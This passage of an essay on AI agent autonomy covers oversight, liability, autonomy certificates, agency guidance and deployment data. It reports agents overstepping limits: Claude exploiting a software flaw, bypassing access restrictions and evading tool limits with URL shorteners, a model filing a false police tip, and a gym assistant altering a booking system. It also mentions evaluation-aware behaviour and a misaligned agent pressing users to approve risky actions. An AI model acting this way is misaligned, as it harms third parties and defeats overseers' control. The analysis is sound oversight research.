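OpenClaw is a standing agent. Its owner can start a run by messaging it, and scheduled tasks can start one without her. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five allied agencies, calls the conditions that prompt an agent to act "triggers". If incoming mail is a trigger, a stranger can start a run. The agencies warn that an attacker could send a phishing email that makes a mail-monitoring agent download malware.

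An owner who follows OpenClaw from her phone sees the messages it sends her, but not the commands it runs on a computer at home. She could learn more from the logs, but the agencies note that agents' logs are often long and repetitive. Agents can also start secondary tasks or create sub-agents without their operators noticing, and some tools act outside the part of the system that anyone monitors. A traveler can check her booking when the agent finishes, but a standing agent keeps running, so its developer has to create occasions for the owner to check its work, perhaps with a weekly list of payments and sent messages.

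An agent can also keep permissions after the reasons for granting them no longer apply. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews this access only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

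One of the agencies' remedies is to issue credentials that expire when the job is complete. This works for booking a trip, but an agent that looks after mail never finishes its job, so its credentials would need an expiry date, and somebody would have to decide whether to renew them.

### Liability for closed and open-ended tasks

Lambert argued that an agent with a specific outcome falls under "a much stricter liability regime" because people know what its developers intended. He thought open-ended agents were a good reason for radically new policies.

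"Stricter" is confusing here, because a producer's intention doesn't matter under strict liability. Intention is more useful in a contract dispute, where a court can compare what the agent delivered with what the user ordered. If the user asked for Thursday and the agent booked Tuesday, the mistake is easy to prove. Lambert's claim is more plausible if it means only that fault is easier to establish when the task is closed.

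Even a very clear goal doesn't determine who is responsible for how an agent pursues it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose task was to reserve gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The task was as closed as booking a flight, but the developer's intention to get the user into a class doesn't determine whether the developer, the user or the gym should compensate the other customer.

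The law can also be strict where there is no task. In common-law countries, the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to open-ended agents because nobody can list in advance what they will do, and the result would be the opposite of what Lambert predicts.

Singapore has not made the distinction. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organizations there remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The main difficulty with open-ended agents is often proving what caused a failure. If the all-accounts assistant pays a false invoice after a year of work, the cause might be an old note in its memory, a new version of the model or a message from another agent. Good records would help a court more than giving the assistant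 a new legal status would.

### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues object to full autonomy whether or not the task has an end. Their argument has three premises:

1. The more control a user cedes to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent takes all the control. They define it as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, since such code might override the limits people set.
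3. The benefits don't require this. Semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

To support the first premise, they collected descriptions of agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news. They identified 14 values at stake and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. They found that the risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each step toward full autonomy, but so do the benefits for efficiency and assistance. For example, an agent that can buy things from a user's bank account saves her time, but it can also empty the account. They reached these conclusions by reasoning rather than measurement, so they can't show how fast the risk grows or whether the last step is worse than the earlier ones.

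Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for human control over catastrophic, irreversible actions, but it has little bearing on low-stakes tasks such as filing newsletters.

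The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Mitchell and colleagues write that they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but in their analysis they also say that several benefits grow with autonomy. Both can be true only if the final step to full autonomy adds very little benefit. That is plausible for payments, which a person can approve in a few seconds, but less so for work made up of thousands of tiny decisions.

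Their definition of full autonomy also differs from L5. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs could count as fully autonomous even if its user approves every command, unless her approval is one of the "predefined constraints". The filing assistant doesn't count, even if its user can only watch, because it writes no code. The argument about ceded control fits L5 better, because an L5 agent's user has given up all control except the off switch.

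Some supporters of full autonomy hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds it, people should still keep some control over it.

### Two exceptions, and the cost of approvals

Feng and colleagues, who also advise against most uses of L5, make two exceptions.

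One exception is an agent in a closed environment. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this as long as the environment stays closed, because people still control the agent by limiting what it can reach.

The other exception is a task so complex that the user's involvement would only make the result worse. If such tasks exist, the first premise is false for them, because keeping control adds risk. But this requires evidence that the agent does better alone, and a user who can't follow the work may also be unable to judge the result. The exception is safest when the result is easy to check even though the work is hard to check, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify.

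Human control also takes time, which the argument leaves out. Suppose the all-accounts assistant asks for approval 60 times a day, and its user needs two minutes to check each request properly. Checking them all would take two hours. If she has only ten minutes, she can spend ten seconds on each request, which is barely enough to read it. If the assistant asks only about the five actions that spend money or are hard to undo, she can spend the full two minutes on each.

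A user who approves every action without reading it gives up as much control as a user at L5. Similarly, some companies' safety tests measure whether an agent can earn money by itself, and Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do so is about as risky as one that needs none. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Keeping some human control therefore serves Mitchell and colleagues' purposes only if people have the time and information to use it.

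### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, gives evidence of what agents do when nobody is approving their actions. It describes four kinds of behavior by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
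- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behavior as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

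The case that drew the most attention came from a gap in the model's instructions, not from the model working around a restriction. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, since any action Anthropic forgot to list would have been forbidden.

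Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases it had found as minimal. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delay is more worrying than the tip because nobody will use an off switch until they know something has gone wrong. Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also made its test environment more closed by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

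These incidents show that a short task with a clear end can still need supervision. They happened in tests and internal use, so they aren't evidence of how often customers' agents do such things.

### Autonomy certificates

Between a ban and free use lie the *autonomy certificates* that Feng and colleagues propose. A developer would obtain one as follows:

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a particular setting.
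2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the results support the case, it issues the certificate, which other developers and agents can read in the agent's metadata. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a better case.
4. After any change to the agent, including its prompts, or to its environment, the developer repeats these steps to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a quicker review.

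The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. A company that depends on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

A claim of "no higher" is hard to prove. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests without once skipping a required approval. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent that ran every half hour and needed approval once per run would act without approval about 50 times a year. The *Careful adoption* guidance says that agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. A certificate is more convincing if the scaffold enforces the approval, because the certifier can then inspect the code instead of relying on the model's behavior.

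Deciding when to renew a certificate is hard for agents that keep running. If a user tells her assistant to stop asking about hotels under $200, the assistant may save a note that becomes part of its prompt. On a strict reading, this change invalidates the certificate. If certifiers ignore such notes, an agent's autonomy can rise gradually without any review. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that there is still no good way to evaluate autonomy, and their assisted evaluation is only a sketch of one.

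### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. One of its examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Under this advice, a company could probably adopt the filing assistant if the mail wasn't sensitive, but not an all-accounts assistant with access to its bank.

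The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend raising an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. They say a person should approve any high-impact action, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Safin and Balta call these approvals checkpoints. The agencies also want escalations, in which the agent stops and asks for help when it is uncertain. Checkpoints protect against the worst actions when the agent fails to ask. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be abolished instead of given to an agent.

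None of this is binding. But *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks, because the firm expects regulators to demand more.

Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but it is more encouraging. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement of January 22, lists four things organizations should do:

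- choose suitable tasks and limit each agent's autonomy, tools and data
- make people accountable, and define the important points at which a person must approve
- use technical controls, such as testing and a list of approved services
- inform and train the people who use the agents

The ministry mentions payments and changes to customer databases as risks to manage, whereas the cybersecurity agencies would keep agents away from sensitive work altogether. On May 20, Singapore published Version 1.5 of its framework, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version added case studies on issues such as systems of several agents and agents bought from other companies.

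The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's IMDA, acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It therefore relies on a few well-chosen approvals. These have a weakness that the framework calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. An employee who has approved 500 correct payments will probably skim the next one. A company could occasionally insert a false request to see whether anyone notices, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

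## How much agents are used now, and with how much freedom

People who call agents "widely deployed" may mean any of four things. Companies sell many of them, many organizations report using one, agents do a large amount of work, or people let them act without review. Suppose a vendor offers the all-accounts email assistant to businesses:

| Meaning of "deployed" | What to count | The vendor's figures |
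|---|---|---|
| Products on sale | agents that a customer can get today | 1 |
| Organizations using one | firms that would say yes in a survey | 2,000 |
| Work done | messages, tool calls or lines of code | 3 million drafts a month |
| Authority to act | actions that nobody reviews first | none, because an employee presses "Send" on every draft |

The vendor could truthfully advertise 2,000 customers and 3 million drafts, although its assistant has never sent a message by itself.

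Google comes close to this pattern. It sells agents and uses them in its own work. AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve that code. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated but humans remained involved. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

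The 88% figure doesn't measure how long the agents worked alone between human inputs, since "steer or contribute" could cover a one-line correction as well as writing half the code. Someone may still have had to approve the other 12% of changes at the end.

Agents can also be given authority over things other than code. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. DeepMind has not disclosed how much of the budget they control, so it is unclear whether this is a small trial or the agents are directing much of the lab's research.

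### Agents on sale

The best record of agent products is Staufer and colleagues' 2025 AI Agent Index. It describes 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, sorts them into three types, and places each type on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale.

| Type of product | Agents | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
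| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs an agent, often L3 to L5 once it runs | 69 of 104 (66%) |

These are typical ranges, and products of the same type can differ. ChatGPT Agent, a chat application, runs at L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works by itself once a user starts it. On six of the enterprise platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that finishes the task with no human involvement. HubSpot's platform requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can run without approval.

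Developers have published least about the safety of the two types that usually run with the most autonomy. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields are empty. Developers of 25 agents disclose no results from internal safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in one each. An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, and the company may have run tests without publishing them. Enterprise vendors also tend to leave guardrails to their customers, which explains some of the gaps. Customers who need to know how an agent behaves without guardrails still lack that information.

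The Index can't show how common autonomous agents are, because its entry requirements exclude simpler agents such as the filing assistant. Staufer and colleagues also worked from public documents, which describe the settings a product offers but not which ones customers choose.

### What organizations report

Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were "at least experimenting" with AI agents. That category includes both a firm where two employees tried an agent for a week and a firm whose agents answer all its customers. McKinsey earns money by advising companies about AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

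Surveys of programmers have a similar problem. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. According to EconoTimes, respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That could include both a function a programmer wrote herself with a lot of advice from a chatbot and one written entirely by an agent. The 42% isn't comparable to Google's 75%, which covers one company in a later year and was reported by the company itself.

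For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. The systems had anywhere from tens of users to over a million a day. Among systems whose builders answered the question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

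The interviews suggest that the low number of steps is often deliberate, and not just a result of short tasks. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Another agent investigates failures in a company's software but can only read the live system, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass strict automated checks before going live.

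Many of these systems might count as workflows instead of agents under Anthropic's April 2026 definition. A survey using that definition would find fewer agents in production, and those agents would probably have more freedom.

The teams gave reliability as their main reason for these limits. Insurers, for example, may learn of an agent's mistake only after it has cost money or delayed a patient's treatment, so the teams want an expert to see the output first. Of the teams that described how they evaluate their systems, 74% relied on people to check the results. Just over half of the systems served the company's own employees, who can catch an error before it reaches a customer.

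Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks and events about agents, and they advise against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. The data are also more than a year old. Their explanation of why teams restrict agents is likely to remain accurate longer than the ten-step figure.

### What Anthropic observed

Companies that run the models can observe agents directly. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees each call in isolation.

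Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may be due to new users, who had doubled the user base by mid-February, and to a return to smaller work tasks after the holidays.

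As people gained experience with Claude, they gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They tend to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, whereas beginners who approve each action have little reason to interrupt.

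Part of the change may come from which users stay, since heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

On the API, Claude itself classified the calls:

- *Safeguards:* 80% came from agents with at least one, such as restricted permissions.
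- *Human involvement:* 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way.
- *Reversibility:* 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.
- *Field:* nearly 50% were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent.

In this sample, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

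Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that monitored email and alerted someone to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real use.

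The sample counts calls, so agents that make many calls are overrepresented. If a coding agent needs 300 calls to fix a bug and the filing assistant needs one for each message, one bug fix counts as much as 300 filed messages. Software's share of deployments could therefore be well below half. The figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude had sometimes identified a person where there was none, but a customer may also review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. The data also cover only one company's models, over a few months around the start of 2026.

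### Who decides what

Turn length is a poor measure of who is in charge, since an agent can work for an hour on a plan its user wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) provides better evidence. It draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

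People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This split looks most like L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is a collaborator, though these are averages and individual sessions may fall at any level.

A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, occasionally more than a hundred. It took about eight per prompt when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

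In these sessions, users who knew more about the subject delegated more work per prompt, and they were also better placed to judge the result. Agents took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. "Expert" here means someone who knows the task, not necessarily programming, so an accountant who has never written code can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. Novices' sessions ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above.

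The study left out non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. In these sessions, software starts the agent and nobody is waiting at the keyboard, so including them would probably show less human direction.

### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded in February that there was a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. The case for this has four parts:

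1. Models can complete long tasks. The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.
2. In practice, Claude rarely works alone for long. Even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.
3. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Better models therefore can't be the whole explanation, and users must have been drawing on autonomy that existing models could already handle.
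4. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The contrast between five hours and 42 minutes is the most striking part of the argument but also the weakest, because METR's figure measures how long the task would take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. If Claude worked at a person's speed, a 42-minute turn would contain 42 minutes of human work, and the gap would be large. At seven times that speed, it would contain about five hours of work, and there would be almost no gap. At 20 times, it would contain 14 hours, and users would be giving Claude longer tasks than it can reliably finish by METR's measure. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable and bases its conclusion on the third and fourth points.

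A 50% success rate is also a generous standard for what a model can "handle". If the risk of failure is the same for every minute a task would take a human, as Ord first proposed and later doubted, a model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would complete 90% of 46-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take a little over four minutes. A user who needs 99% reliability would then waste little of the model's ability by checking in every few minutes.

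More recent evidence from real research work supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, so the agents do a great deal of work. But they fail so often when working alone that much of the human involvement is necessary.

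The steady growth in long turns suggests that something besides new models was lengthening them, which is a narrower conclusion than Anthropic draws. Anthropic itself lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible causes. Of these, only growing trust clearly implies that users had been holding back. A user who gives Claude a bigger project in January than in October may just have had a bigger project. The later fall is also a problem for Anthropic's conclusion, because nobody would take it as evidence that models had become less capable.

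Anthropic's internal figures can be read the opposite way, as showing that autonomy was keeping pace with capability. Success rose while interventions fell, as one would expect if the agent had improved and its users had adjusted promptly.

The argument also depends on an assumption Anthropic doesn't state, that more freedom would have been useful. Most turns may be short because most requests are small. The filing assistant takes a few seconds per message however capable its model is, and more autonomy wouldn't help its user. The reasons for interruptions are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Those interruptions mostly look useful. In another 7%, users wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment, and some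 of these might reflect unused autonomy.

The best evidence for an overhang is that the same people went from approving each action to approving none while they had access to much the same models. This doesn't show that the results stayed as good. An experiment could test that by randomly assigning similar tasks to sessions with and without approvals, using one model, and comparing the errors that remain. If there were no more errors without approvals, the approvals had been limiting the agent without reducing errors.

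There is probably some overhang in programming, where tests catch many mistakes and users can undo most edits, but its size is unknown. Outside programming, it is often reasonable to let an agent do less than it can, to avoid errors that are expensive or hard to notice. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed knew their agents could do more and chose to limit them.

### Delegating, waiting and interrupting

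Most users of Claude Code work with it in short exchanges. They give an instruction, wait less than a minute, read the result and give the next instruction, about four times in a session. Users average 20 hours a week this way, according to Anthropic. In 2024, Lambert had expected agents to work for hours or days at a time.

Agents that work in the background are closer to what he described. Two-thirds of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had agents that could work while the user did something else. Some of these agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Users accept the wait because a person used to take about ten times as long to do the same job. Voice agents are an exception, since a caller won't wait two minutes for an answer.

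Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users stopped it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were for missing credentials or access. If the all-accounts assistant is moving a trip, it might ask its user to choose between two flights while she is in a meeting, and wait for her answer. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

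Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents they examined. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them.

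## Whether growing capability means wide deployment

The case for expecting agents to spread quickly usually starts from a graph. METR plots the length of task that AI models can complete, and the line rises steeply. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which disputes the usual reading, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Getting from the graph to that conclusion takes five premises:

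1. Agents can complete longer and longer tasks.
2. The tasks in the tests resemble the work people are paid to do.
3. Agents are reliable enough to leave alone with that work.
4. Running them is affordable, and enough chips exist.
5. Organizations grant agents authority about as fast as capability allows.

If all five premises are true, agents will soon do a great deal of paid work that nobody reviews. Weaker kinds of deployment don't require all five. A company can sell a million email assistants that only draft replies, as long as the assistants are cheap and the drafts are worth editing. The filing assistant doesn't depend on the first premise, because sorting a message takes a person a few seconds.

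### Longer tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
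2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

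These numbers are not quite consistent. Going from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months between the two reports takes about 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27), or one every 4.2 months. Differences in the tasks, the models or the period could each explain the discrepancy.

| Possible reason | What would make both figures right |
|---|---|
| The new tasks are harder for their length | Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 34 minutes on them instead of an hour |
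| The reports are further apart than the models | the two models came out about 17 months apart |
| The trend covers only recent models | horizons doubled every 5.6 months for the first eight months, then every 3.6 |

The seemingly small difference between the two paces grows when people extrapolate. Another year of growth from 27 hours would give about 270 hours at the faster pace and 196 at the slower one.

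METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and people had often guessed their lengths instead of timing someone doing them. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. But changing the tasks doesn't necessarily change the results much. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

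METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more trustworthy than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a model with an estimated 27-hour horizon could have one as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The growth rate could still be biased if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

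Multiplying human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for an AI than 30-minute tasks. Above and below that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, which is entirely above that range.

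The first premise is therefore well supported for software tasks with checkable answers. It is less certain that the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, written when horizons were already growing about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of computing spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

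### Tests and paid work

METR's main tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can score the result. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

The all-accounts assistant would get both kinds of task. "Move my Thursday flight to Friday" is close to what METR tests, since a program can check the booking. "Sort out the misunderstanding with the client in Chicago" is very different, because the cause may lie in a phone call the assistant never heard, and the client may be polite about a bad reply and then take her business elsewhere.

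Models score lower on tests of whether their work is usable. The coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to test whether the maintainer of a software project would merge an AI-written change. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

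METR has also begun to test judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

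The same unevenness appears within a single company. OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. Udinmwen reports that agents there handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks that involve inference. A manager who knew only the average would trust the agents too little to check training runs and far too much to do the coding tasks.

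A defender of the premise can answer that agents are only behind in their weak domains and will catch up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If all horizons grew tenfold a year, work with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's would be two years behind.

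That answer assumes the growth rates match, which there is some reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Correct answers in those fields are easy to verify, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. A developer can reward a model for passing a test millions of times, but would have to wait months to learn whether clients stayed.

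Part of the gap comes from missing background, which is easier to fix. When METR calls a task two hours long, it means two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. An agent that starts work inside a company is in much the same position. The company can give it old mail, records and notes from earlier tasks, which should help with the misunderstanding in Chicago if the facts are written down somewhere. But this material won't give the agent, or anyone training it, a quick way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

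### Reliability

Few people would leave an agent alone with tasks it completes only half the time. Ord's formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* converts one success rate into another. Under his original assumption of a constant risk per minute of human work, an agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/T),

where T is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks.

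Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data persuaded Ord to give up this assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Hamilton used a slightly more general formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's first model. If k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. They clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

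For a 27-hour horizon, the two versions give these limits:

| Required success rate | Longest task if the risk is constant (k = 1) | Longest task if the risk declines (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
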